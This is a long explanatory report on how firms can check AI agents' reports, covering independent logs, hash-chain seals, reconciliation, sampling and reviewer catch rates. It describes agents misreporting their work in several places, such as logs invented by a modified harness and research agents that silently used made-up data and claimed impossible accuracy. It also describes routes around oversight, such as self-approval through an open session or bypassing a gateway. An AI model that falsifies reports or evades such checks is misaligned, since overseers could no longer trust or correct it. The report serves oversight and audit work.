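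The verdict for March is "contradicted" because of the March 9 change alone. Without that change, the verdict would be "undecidable" because of March 17 and March 26. An auditor who stopped at the first violation would miss two problems that the utility needs to fix. The IAASB's standard requires a practitioner who finds both missing evidence and a material misstatement to describe both.

One unapproved change in 412 may not seem to deserve the same verdict as a hundred, so the utility could make a weaker claim, that operators approved at least 99% of the changes. It would take at least five unapproved changes to refute this claim. But the auditor would need to know the total to calculate the percentage, so a complete independent record would matter even for refuting it.

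### Where the assumptions fail

Zhao's proofs assume that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may omit actions but never invents them. They also assume that independent writers accurately record what reaches them, that the audited party cannot alter or forge those records, and that an approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's holder. A treatment works cannot safely take any of these assumptions for granted.

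Agents sometimes log actions they never took. If this agent might do so, an unapproved change that appears only in its log may not have happened, and the auditor would need to confirm it in the historian before calling the claim contradicted. The log would also be even weaker evidence for the claim, because it could include invented actions as well as omit real ones.

The historian can also be wrong or incomplete. Historians commonly save storage by ignoring small changes or by taking readings at intervals. If this one reads the setpoint once a minute, the agent could raise the dose and lower it again within 40 seconds without the historian recording either change. The clocks can also disagree. On March 4, one system recorded the approval and another recorded the change, and their timestamps put the approval 25 seconds earlier. If the server's clock was 30 seconds slow, the operator actually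 approved the change 5 seconds after the agent made it, and the agent broke the policy.

Some actions may also bypass the record. If the agent changed a setpoint by connecting directly to the pump controller, a log kept by the software that relays its commands would miss the change. A data historian that reads the setpoint from the controller would show it, however the change was made. This is a good reason to choose an independent record as close as possible to the physical process. Zhao's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and a sufficient case would also need evidence that no action can bypass the record.

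The operator may not have given the approval. Control room staff sometimes share a login or leave a session open through a shift, and an agent that can use the operator's browser might be able to approve its own request. The authorization server would accurately record a valid approval from the operator's account, and the auditor would find nothing wrong.

Independence may be the hardest assumption for a small utility to meet. The same two people might run its agent, authorization server and historian. Those people would be part of the audited party, so none of the three records would be independent. The utility could ask an outside company to hold the grant log, or have the historian send someone else a copy of each record as it is written.

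### What the verdict leaves open

Even if every assumption holds, a grant shows only that a signed-in operator approved certain values at a certain time. It doesn't show that the operator looked at the water-quality readings or understood why the agent requested the change. It also doesn't establish who is legally responsible if the dose was wrong.

Asking the operator to approve every change separately might not help. With 412 changes in a month, or about 13 a day, the operator might start approving them by reflex. Zhao prefers each approval to cover a limited batch of changes, which an auditor can still check against the grant. The limits have to be meaningful, because a grant for any dose between 0 and 5 mg/L would make the claim easy to support but nearly useless to the public.

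Approval also doesn't make a decision correct. Brandes separates the truth of a decision record from the merits of the decision, and the same distinction applies here. If an operator approved a dangerous dose, the records would still support the utility's claim. The regulator would need a different claim to cover safety, perhaps that chlorine in the treated water stayed within the permitted range. Records of this kind can't settle some rules. Zhao's example is a rule that an email must disclose no identifying information, which requires someone to read and interpret the text. A policy that the agent should change the dose "only when conditions justify it" would have the same problem.

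The paper also leaves out several things that a professional engagement would have to deal with. It doesn't cover materiality (when an exception is too minor to matter) or sampling (how many of the 412 changes an auditor would examine). It omits the auditor's own independence, although the IAASB doesn't allow a practitioner to accept an engagement if there is reason to believe that independence requirements won't be met. Zhao also sets aside cases in which one agent delegates tasks to another, and privacy, which matters because the grant log records individual operators' work in detail.

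Zhao did not test the method. The proofs show what follows from the model, and the email case is a teaching example in which no agent ran. Zhao proposes a test in which researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, remove some records or fields, and see whether auditors reach the right verdicts and how long each check takes. Until someone runs such a test, a utility could reasonably use the method to write its claims and choose its records, but would not know how often two auditors with the same records would agree.

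## Keeping a record the AI system does not write

Only an independent record can settle a claim like the water utility's, and an agent is unlikely to come with one. Dai and colleagues used a language model to search the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. It found none, and neither did a second model from another company. Three frameworks kept a log that could only grow, but the running software wrote that log itself. The other thirteen kept no such log. A firm that buys an agent therefore has to arrange the record itself, and must first decide who should write it.

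### Five possible writers

Suppose again that an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for $4,180. The table lists five possible writers of the payment record, from least to most independent. A tool gateway is separate software that passes each request from the harness to the tools.

| Writer | What it sees | What it misses | Who can change the record | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its own requests and the responses it received | Whatever it leaves out or gets wrong | The agent | Almost none |
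| Harness | The requests and responses it handles | Anything it drops, and actions by another route | The team that runs it, and the agent if it can reach the files | Storage |
| Tool gateway | The exact request and the grant | Requests that avoid it, and what happens after the bank accepts one | The team that runs it | Setting it up and closing other routes |
| Target system (bank, document store, plant historian) | The effect of the action | The agent's reasons and, on a shared account, who acted | Its administrators | A separate account for the agent, and work to match the records |
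| Outside party | Whatever passes through it or is sent to it | Steps inside the firm | The outside party | Fees, and sharing data |

A gateway has the exact details of a request before anything happens, and it can refuse a payment that has no valid grant. Zhao recommends sending consequential actions through such a gateway and letting it write the record. But a gateway in front of the payment system is little use if the agent can also log in to the bank's website. Dai and colleagues addressed this by confining the harness to a network whose only exit was their logging software. In 84 runs, no connection got out any other way.

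The gateway's log also needs its own login. In the researchers' earlier runs, the harness and the outside recorder shared a database account, so the harness could have added entries to the record meant to check it. It did not do so in any of those runs, and the researchers later gave them separate accounts.

The target system has the best evidence of what happened, but its independence depends on who runs it. A bank keeps its records outside the firm, whereas a document store or plant historian usually belongs to the firm, whose administrators may be able to alter it. Many systems also log changes but not reads. If the agent says it compared the supplier's bank details with the approved list, the firm can test this only if the document store logs each time someone opens the list.

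The company that hosts the language model could also be the outside party, because it may keep a copy of every exchange with the model. Dai's team retrieved the provider's copies of 708 exchanges, and all matched the team's own record exactly. For two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of exchanges. A firm that wants to rely on these copies should secure access to them in its contract and practice retrieving them before a dispute arises. The copies would show a payment request from the model, for example, but not whether the bank made the payment.

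For payments, the gateway's and the bank's logs together probably cover most of what an auditor needs. The gateway's log shows what the agent requested and under which grant, and the bank's shows what happened to the money. For a low-stakes task that is easy to undo, the target system's existing log may be enough.

### What a seal can prove

Vendors often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails. These logs protect integrity, which means that nobody has changed the entries since they were written. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint.

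Real hash functions are too complicated to work by hand, so this example uses a toy one that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the payment in dollars and keeps the last three digits. An agent makes three payments.

| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,180 | 3 × 0 + 4,180 = 4,180 | 180 |
| 2 | $950 | 3 × 180 + 950 = 1,490 | 490 |
| 3 | $2,300 | 3 × 490 + 2,300 = 3,770 | 770 |

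Now suppose someone changes the second payment to $650. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 190 for entry 2, but the log has 490. If the culprit also changes 490 to 190, entry 3 comes to 870 and the log has 770. Deleting entry 2 fails as well, because entry 3 then comes to 840. (The toy function is weak, since a payment of $1,950 would also give 490. With a real one such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute like this.)

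Someone who controls the whole log can still recalculate every fingerprint after the edit and produce a consistent chain that ends in 870. A digital signature makes this harder because the log's writer signs with a secret key, and an intruder without that key cannot sign the new version. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But if the harness holds the secret key, whoever controls the harness can sign a rewritten chain.

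An outside checkpoint closes this gap. The firm regularly sends its latest fingerprint, here 770, to somebody else, such as its auditor or a timestamping service. A rewritten chain that ends in 870 no longer matches the fingerprint sent out, and the auditor cannot learn anything about the payments from the number 770. The checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. If the firm sends one at midnight, someone could rewrite the day's entries at 11 p.m., or delete the last few, and the chain would still be consistent.

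Write-once storage blocks anyone from overwriting or deleting an entry until a set date, so it keeps the original, whereas a hash chain only reveals that somebody changed an entry. This protection is only as strong as the limits on the storage's administrators. The database that held the researchers' outside record blocked all edits and deletions by the accounts that wrote to it, but its owner could have switched that rule off.

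*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that combines several of these methods. It groups entries into batches and calculates a fingerprint for each batch that lets a firm prove a single entry belongs to it. In a batch of 1,024 entries, the proof takes ten other fingerprints and reveals none of the other entries. The system posts the batch fingerprints to a public blockchain as checkpoints. In tests, mostly on artificial workloads, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms.

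They see a blockchain as worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on someone neutral. For internal audit, they consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient. Two firms with an agreed auditor could use a timestamping service. Most accounting firms and utilities already answer to an auditor or regulator, so they probably don't need a blockchain.

None of these methods can detect an action that never entered the log. Suppose the agent also paid $1,200 to another supplier after the first payment, and the harness did not record it. The calculations in the table would not change. The fingerprints would still be 180, 490 and 770, the signatures would be valid, the auditor's checkpoint would match, and the storage would have preserved every entry it received. A bank statement showing four payments would expose the omission. Bindschaedler's team lists completeness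 as something their recorder does not try to guarantee.

### Twenty-eight false logs

The false records that passed their own seal check came from aider, a coding harness. Dai and colleagues gave aider a hash chain and then altered it to write false records. In 14 runs, it left the model's reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, claiming that the agent had rerun the tests and all had passed. A record kept outside the harness exposed the falsification in all 28 runs.

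One part of the outside record logged every message between the harness and the model, and the other logged every program the harness started and every file that changed. Software then checked the harness's log for each item in the outside record, which revealed omissions, and checked the outside record for each item in the harness's log, which revealed inventions and alterations. This is reconciliation, which means matching two records item by item in both directions and explaining every item left over. The recording and one direction of the matching took about 230 lines of code, and the other direction took another 15 to 26 lines for each log format.

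Those 28 runs were an easy test, because the researchers knew what was false. For a harder test, they fixed the matching rules in advance, collected 84 new logs from three harnesses, copied 66 of them and made one change to each copy. The checks caught 64 of the 66 changes and reported no invented or altered item in the 84 originals. The rules were not simply too loose to find anything, because the checks flagged every original when the researchers compared it with the outside record of a different run.

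The comparison also found genuine gaps. SWE-agent, the harness that discards a reply containing several tool requests, had left 37 of the model's 412 requests out of its logs. It had refused nearly all 37, so the missing entries were mostly attempts rather than completed actions. An auditor would still want to know that an agent had tried to make a payment and been refused.

In an earlier round, which used only the exceptions the researchers had listed beforehand, the checks falsely flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. Most were flagged because the last tool response of a run never goes back to the model, so the record of messages didn't contain it. After the researchers added exceptions for such cases, only one log remained flagged. A firm can expect many similar harmless mismatches when it first compares two records, and someone will have to work through them.

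Each exception also creates a category that nobody checks. An exception covered one of the two changes that the harder test missed, in which the researchers had changed "failed" to "passed" in a final tool response. A firm that ignores all mismatches under $5, or all those from one supplier, should still examine some of them at random.

Both parts of the outside record were necessary. In 11 further runs, the harness gave the model the same false test result that it wrote in its log, so the record of messages contained the false result too. The record of programs showed that the test had failed in all 11.

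The study covers five harnesses and 14 coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, and it assumes that whoever runs the outside record is honest. An AI system that knew the rules found one gap in them, which the researchers then closed. The researchers could compare text word for word, but accounting and plant records will probably be harder to match because, for example, a bank and a harness record the same payment in different formats and at slightly different times.

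### The argument for a sealed log alone

*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, an undated post on a European Commission discussion site by the maker of a signed-receipt tool, argues for stronger seals. It says a log becomes evidence when a stranger can check it without trusting the firm. Each action produces a signed receipt in a published format, and a checking program that shares no code with the original can verify it. The receipts are numbered, and the last one carries an end marker. If an agent acts three times and the log holds only receipts 0 and 2, the program reports that receipt 1 is missing.

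A log sealed with outside checkpoints would settle many disputes. A firm in a dispute over what an agent did eighteen months ago has a strong motive to change its records, and the seal would show that it hadn't. Sealing a log is also much cheaper than running a second recording system, and auditors already accept internal records when the controls around them work.

Numbering can reveal a lost receipt, but it can't reveal an action for which the software never issued one. If the harness fails to record the second of three actions, it gives the third the number the second should have had, and the sequence has no gap. This can happen without dishonesty, as SWE-agent's missing requests show. Numbers would work better if the gateway issued them and refused any action without one, but the gateway would then be a second writer.

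A seal on the agent's log is still useful alongside an independent record. Suppose the firm's managers learn that the bank statement shows four payments and the log shows three. They could add the fourth entry undetected before the auditor compares the two, unless the log was sealed and the auditor already held a checkpoint from before the change.

### What an entry should contain

A log entry should let a checker find the same action in another record and decide whether the action followed the firm's policy. The fields below combine the event format of Bindschaedler and colleagues with Zhao's sample entries. The payment details are invented.

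| Field | Example | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier | PAY-0312-0047, also in the bank's reference field | Find the same payment in both records |
| Time | March 12, 2026, 14:02:10 UTC | See whether approval came before payment |
| Action requested and action sent | Pay $4,180.00 to the account ending 7731 for invoice 2291 | Compare the model's request with what the payment system received |
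| Identity | The agent's own account, acting for a named clerk | Separate the agent's actions from other people's |
| Grant and policy | Grant 882, approved by the finance manager under payment policy version 6 | Test whether the approval covered these exact details |
| Versions | Model, harness, instructions and tool definitions | Confirm that this is the agent the firm tested |
| Documents used | Fingerprints of the invoice and the approved supplier list | Identify the versions the agent opened |
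| Result | "Queued for second signature", with any later status | Tell an accepted request from a completed payment |
| Delegation | None, or the agent that passed on the task | Trace the instruction back to a person |

An IETF draft on agent authorization lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. According to Zhao, these include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet the draft's minimum without showing who received a payment.

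The shared identifier makes it much easier to match log entries to payments. If the firm pays the same supplier $4,180 twice in one day, nobody can tell from the amounts which entry belongs to which payment. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another IETF draft, proposes that each request carry an identifier that every service along the way can write in its own record. The gateway or the authorization server should probably issue it, because an agent that chose its own identifiers might use one twice, and two payments could then look like one.

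The version fields need to cover more than the model, because a firm can change an agent's behavior considerably by removing an approval step or adding a tool while keeping the same model. If the entries name only the model, the firm cannot show that an approval step was in place on the day of a disputed payment.

### Why the agent's reasoning is only a lead

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a firm may be able to log it. This reasoning is a self-report, so it may not show why the agent acted, and storing it in an independent record doesn't make it more reliable. If the agent writes "the bank details match the approved list", the record proves only that the agent wrote that sentence. When Dai and colleagues gave AI examiners their outside record alongside the harness's log, most of what the examiners cited from the outside record was the agent's own words.

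A checker can still use the agent's written reasoning to decide where to look. If the agent wrote that the approved list would not open and that it would assume the details were correct, the checker should examine that payment first. An admission like this is more reliable than a claim that the check was done, because an agent that skipped the check could easily make that claim. The document store's record is better evidence of the check, but it shows only that the agent opened the list, not that it compared the details.

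Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the agent's reasoning out of their recorder. They point out that its form varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a model provider's contract may forbid logging it. These are stronger reasons for leaving it out of the permanent record than for not keeping it at all, because anyone investigating a false report will want every lead available. Where the contract allows, a firm could reasonably keep the reasoning for a short time, apart from the evidence and labeled as the agent's own account.

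### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires logging but does not specify who should write the log, and this duty does not apply yet. Zhao gives its start dates as December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The duty covers an agent based on its use or the product it belongs to, and an agent that only pays invoices may well not be covered.

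Two technical standards are meant to supply more detail. ISO/IEC 24970 sets out capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. ISO, the international standards body, lists it as in the last production steps before publication. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went to national members for comment in May and was still awaiting approval at the end of September.

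VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, reports that the European standard is intended to support the AI Act and refers to the ISO one. The topics VDE lists include using risk management to choose which events to log, monitoring a system after its release, and instructions for users. The list does not include who should write the log, although the standard may cover that under another heading.

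The IETF draft on agent authorization requires tamper-evident audit records but, as the three payments showed, these protect only what somebody recorded. Kuehlewind and Birkholz go further by having the user's side, the agent and each outside service keep separate records. Each service records the request it received, not the agent's account of it. They allow one organization to fill several of these roles, but warn that a recorder on the agent's side might collude with the agent. To address this, they propose either using an independent recorder or registering the records in an outside log. Registration seems weaker because it cannot reveal a record that nobody submitted.

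Neither draft creates a legal duty. The one by Kuehlewind and Birkholz is an individual proposal that expires on November 19, 2026 unless they renew it. Zhao suggests future guidance under which each firm would name a second writer for every type of consequential action and routinely reconcile the two records. Until a rule requires this, a firm could probably comply with Article 12 and still have no independent record of what its agent did.

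### Volume, privacy and retention

Recording each action takes little storage or computing time. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that their recorder added 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds per action. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would therefore produce about 1.9 gigabytes of records a year. Blockchain checkpoints, at the price they measured of $2.30 per 100,000 actions, would add about $84 a year.

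Keeping full content takes more space. Dai and colleagues calculated that their outside record needed 1.08 times the space of the logs it checked, but their software used 2.78 times. Two of the harnesses rewrote their entire log at every step, and the recorder saved each version. Recording added about a thousandth of a second to each exchange with the model. Staff time will probably cost a firm much more than storage, because people have to explain the mismatches. Neither team measured how long that takes.

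Privacy is harder to deal with. An independent record often holds a second copy of suppliers' bank details, customers' letters and employees' approvals, and having them all in one place makes it a target for thieves. Zhao advises keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs and limiting who can read them and for how long.

Bindschaedler's system stores the full content of each action separately from the hash chain and encrypts each action with a different key. An auditor who wants to examine three actions out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. But if a court ordered the release of the key to a whole batch, every action in it would become readable. Storing the content separately also lets a firm delete personal details later without breaking the chain, because the chain holds only their fingerprints. A fingerprint of something short, such as an account number,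 gives little protection by itself, since a computer can try every possible number until one matches.

A firm that deletes records too early may be unable to tell whether a claim is true. If it keeps the agent's log for five years but the gateway's log for 90 days, it can't use the gateway's log to check an action from four months ago, and the agent's log, which it still has, is the less reliable of the two. The firm should choose one retention period for all the records needed to check a claim, based on how long after an action somebody might dispute it. It also has to keep the public keys and software needed to read old entries, and to check whether outside parties will keep their copies for as long. Dai's team collected the model provider's copies within 24 hours of each run, so their result doesn't show that the copies would still be available a year later.

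## Human review: how much to check and what reviewers miss

An independent record is useful only if the firm compares the agent's reports with it. Software can do much of the comparing, such as matching 40,000 payments to the bank's statements. But a person usually has to judge whether an invoice supports a payment, or whether an agent had a good reason to change a setting, and few firms can afford to have people review every report. A firm therefore has to choose how many reports its reviewers will check, and the right number depends partly on how often they miss errors in the reports they do check.

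### How many reports to check

Suppose that a share p of an agent's reports are false and a reviewer checks n of them at random. The chance that all n are true is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one false report is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of finding one, the reviewer needs 59 checks if 5% of the reports are false and 299 if 1% are.

A firm will more often use the formula in reverse. If 299 random checks find no false reports, the firm can be 95% confident that less than 1% of all the reports are false. At that rate, nearly 400 of 40,000 reports could still be false.

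These figures assume that reviewers recognize every false report they check. If they recognize only a share d of them, called the catch rate, then pd replaces p in the formula, because a check finds a misreport only if the report is false and the reviewer notices. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one misreport. With 1% of reports false and a catch rate of 60%, that number rises from 299 to 498.

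| Share of reports that are false | Reviewer catches all | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 | 14,978 |

Finding no misreports is also weaker evidence when the reviewer's catch rate is low. If the reviewer catches 60% of misreports, 299 checks that find none rule out only misreport rates above about 1.7%.

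The formula assumes that the reviewer has an independent 60% chance of catching each false report. Real reviewers may instead miss the same kind of error every time. One might catch every wrong amount but never notice a wrong supplier. If 60% of the errors in a test were wrong amounts and the rest were wrong suppliers, this reviewer would score 60%. But if the agent only gets suppliers wrong, the reviewer will find no errors, whether they check 498 reports or 5,000. A firm should therefore measure the catch rate separately for each kind of misreport it worries about.

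### Where random checks fail

Random checks are bad at finding rare errors. If 4 of 40,000 payment entries are false, 299 checks have only about a 3% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the firm would have to check about 21,000 entries, more than half the total. Missing the false entries is a minor problem if they are for $12 each, but a serious one if any is a $600,000 payment to an account nobody approved.

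The usual remedy is to check every entry where a single error would be serious and to sample the rest. An accounts department might check all payments above $25,000 and every change to a supplier's bank details. If 600 of 40,000 entries meet either test, the reviewer checks those 600 and a random sample of the other 39,400. Without the random sample, nobody would check the small payments. Auditors also have more refined methods that weight a sample by value.

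Software can also screen every entry and pass the doubtful ones to a person. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) advise that a log search for rare and serious events, such as an agent deleting a database, should be designed to miss as few as possible, because people can easily check by hand whether the few flagged cases are real.

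Even checking every entry in the agent's log won't reveal an action the log omits, such as the water utility's dosing change of March 26. Reviewers should therefore draw one sample from the independent record, to find omitted actions, and another from the agent's log, to find invented ones. If software can already match the two records in full, reviewers should focus on questions that matching can't settle.

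### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Most firms don't know what share of errors their reviewers catch, because they have no count of the errors that were missed. A firm can estimate this catch rate by planting errors. Someone other than the reviewer takes, say, 50 ordinary reports, makes each one false in a known way and mixes them into the reviewer's queue. If the reviewer flags 30 of them, the estimated catch rate is 60%.

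Because fifty is a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. If 1% of the agent's reports are false, the firm would need roughly 400 to 670 checks. That range is precise enough to plan staffing, and the firm can narrow it by adding the results of later tests.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A total that doesn't add up is much easier to notice than a payment to the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names. The firm can draw on its own past misreports, but those are the ones somebody caught, so a test based on them may overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Planting too many could also make reviewers more alert than they normally are. The firm has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before they reach the ledger or the physical plant.

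A test of reviewers should include reports known to be correct, because a reviewer who flagged everything would have a perfect catch rate. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI systems that check other AI systems' code and results, warns against trusting a catch rate quoted without the false alarm rate, and this warning applies equally to human reviewers.

### Approval fatigue

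*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a planted-error test of people using Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused.

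With a catch rate of 13.6% and 1% of reports false, a firm would need 2,202 checks instead of 299. The catch rate also fell within a session. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. By the formula, that drop more than triples the number of checks needed, and the extra checks would probably tire the reviewer further. A firm therefore has to use more reviewers, shorten sessions or ask reviewers to approve fewer things, rather than give the same person a longer list.

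Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Most commands are safe, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and neither figure shows that users are careless. The planted commands are better evidence of how carefully users check, because users should have refused every one.

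There are reasons to discount the 13.6%. Anthropic published it to justify replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer, and no outside group appears to have repeated the study. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake. An operator responsible for a town's drinking water would probably refuse more often. But operators and accounts clerks also get tired and see long runs of harmless requests, so the decline over a session is likely to apply to them better than the rate itself. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

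The same pressure can affect a whole company. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company whose technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI. They counted pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are accepted into the product. By April 2026, the number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

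The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and to have handled the extra work by approving it without comment.

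*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in the review of code from 224 organizations. Among the heaviest users of agents, the share of changes that another person formally reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

The thinner review at He and colleagues' company did not obviously lower quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier review may have added little, or automated review may have made up for the loss. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects. Such measures would be even less reassuring in an accounts department, because faulty software often fails visibly, while a payment to the wrong supplier can go unnoticed until somebody checks the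 ledger against another record.

### Automation bias

Reviewers miss errors when they are tired, but they may also trust the system too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes the research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, such as when a reviewer accepts an agent's false statement that the bank details match. They make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it, such as a duplicate payment that raised no alert.

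Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes a recent experiment in which auditors' judgments varied with how sophisticated they believed their data tool was. The effect disappeared when a supervisor had voiced concern that auditors were paying too little attention to signs of a misstatement. Such a warning is easy to give, but an experiment can't show whether it would still work after many repetitions.

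In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tested AI systems for harmful behavior, with and without help from AI agents. They found more ways to make the systems misbehave when they had help. But they often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change, so the final judgments were less their own.

Outside auditing, Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports a randomized experiment with more than 1,300 teachers. They were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it. The teachers knew how to grade, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the result.

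*Trusting the Tool* notes that reviewers can also trust an automated aid too little, often because of its false alarms. Gies Business (2026), the business school at the University of Illinois, describes an experiment that tested whether auditors would be more open to information from an AI system after writing about their strongest professional skills. Other auditors wrote about their weakest skills, and both groups then worked through an audit case that included such information. If a firm only warns its reviewers about AI errors, they may catch more false reports but also wrongly flag more correct ones, which is another reason to test them on both.

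None of these experiments involved engineers checking a design or operators running a plant, and the research on auditors is still early. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters predict that automating audit work will lower auditors' motivation and, with it, the quality of their judgment. The paper proposes two experiments and has no results yet.

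Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A reviewer checking a payment could write down the supplier and amount from the invoice and bank record before reading the agent's report. The agent could link to the exact line of the invoice instead of writing a paragraph on why the payment was correct.

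Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as Zhao summarizes it, requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias. The duty does not apply yet, because it starts on the same dates as the logging duty in Article 12. Awareness is a modest standard that a firm could perhaps meet with a training course, without ever learning what its reviewers miss. To find out whether the oversight worked, a regulator would do better to ask for the catch rate and how the firm measured it.

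### What the reviewer can see

Even an alert, skeptical reviewer will miss an error that leaves no trace in the material provided. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied this with two AI systems that carry out research and write papers on it. They gave the systems an invented classification task with all the data supplied, then read the code and logs to see what the systems had done.

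Both systems sometimes replaced the supplied data with made-up data, or used only part of it, without saying so in the paper. One of them did this in 5 of 20 runs. In two of those runs it reported 100% accuracy, although Luo and colleagues had deliberately mislabeled a fifth of the test data, which capped accuracy at 80%. A reviewer who knew about the cap could have spotted the problem from the paper alone. The other system made up a data set in one run and reported 66% accuracy, which would not have looked suspicious because the cap was 70%. The log recorded the substitution and the reason for it, which was to save time.

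Luo and colleagues then tested how much the extra material helps a reviewer. The reviewer was an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which looked for four flaws in research method, such as letting test data leak into training. For each flaw it judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. (Made-up data was not one of the four, so the scores don't show how well the model would have detected it.)

| What the AI reviewer received | Flawed projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged | Correct overall |
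|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47% | 44% | 51% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% | 74% |

With only the paper, the reviewer did about as well as chance. With the logs and code too, it caught considerably more problems and raised fewer false alarms. The reviewer was a 2025 model, and a newer one would probably do better with or without the logs and code. The more serious limitation is that the logs were accurate. When the researchers planted a flaw in the code, they changed the logs to match, so the test does not cover logs that conceal what happened.

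Reviewers need more than access to an agent's work, because nobody can read all of it. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted errors in the output of their own AI research system and asked people to review it. One group received the paper and the code. A second group could also question an AI tool that searches the full record of the work, traces claims to their evidence and reruns analyses. The proportion of findings that matched a planted error was nine times as high in the second group as in the first. The tool's developers ran the study, so an independent test might find a smaller benefit. But the first group already had the code, so their difficulty must have been finding the relevant part of it.

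An accounts reviewer who sees only the agent's summary is in a similar position to the reviewer who sees only the paper. The accounts reviewer should have the invoice, the approved supplier list, the grant and the bank's record, with the relevant lines already marked by software that matches the records rather than by the agent under review.

### Approving actions one at a time or in batches

Every firm that uses an agent must choose whether to have a person approve each action or a bounded batch, meaning a list of planned actions with limits on what each one may do. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run single commands but 39% of the plans it presents. This suggests that they read plans more carefully. It doesn't prove that they catch more errors in plans, since they may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or would prefer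 another approach.

Reviewing payments in a batch can reveal patterns that no single approval prompt shows. Suppose an accounts clerk has to approve 60 payments a day. Sixty prompts at ten seconds each take ten minutes, and each shows one payment with nothing to compare it to. If the clerk spends the same ten minutes on a list of all 60, they can sort it by supplier, notice that two invoices have the same number, and ask why a firm that normally bills $900 has billed $9,000.

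One careless click can now release 60 payments. To reduce the possible loss, the grant for the batch could list each payee, account and amount, cap the total at $150,000 and expire at the end of the day. The payment gateway would then refuse any payment that differs from the list, so the clerk would not need to watch the agent make the payments.

Some actions still deserve individual approval, such as the first payment to a new supplier or a chemical dose outside the normal range. If the batch covers routine payments, the clerk might see three individual requests a day instead of 60. Three requests won't cause the fatigue that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts, and their rarity is a signal to look closely.

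Neither arrangement shows what the approver understood, but planting an error in an occasional batch would at least show whether they were reading it.

### Separating the doer from the checker

Separation of duties is meant to stop any one person from both making an error and hiding it. In accounting, different people enter an invoice, release the payment and check the bank statement.

A firm that uses agents can appear to have separation of duties when it doesn't. Two agents that share an account or take instructions from the same person are not separate parties, whatever the firm calls them. The person who sets up an agent has a stake in its success, so they should not be the only one to review its work. Reviewers should not plant the test errors used to measure how many errors they catch. A firm with three employees can't separate all these roles, but it could at least have an outside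 bookkeeper compare the records each month.

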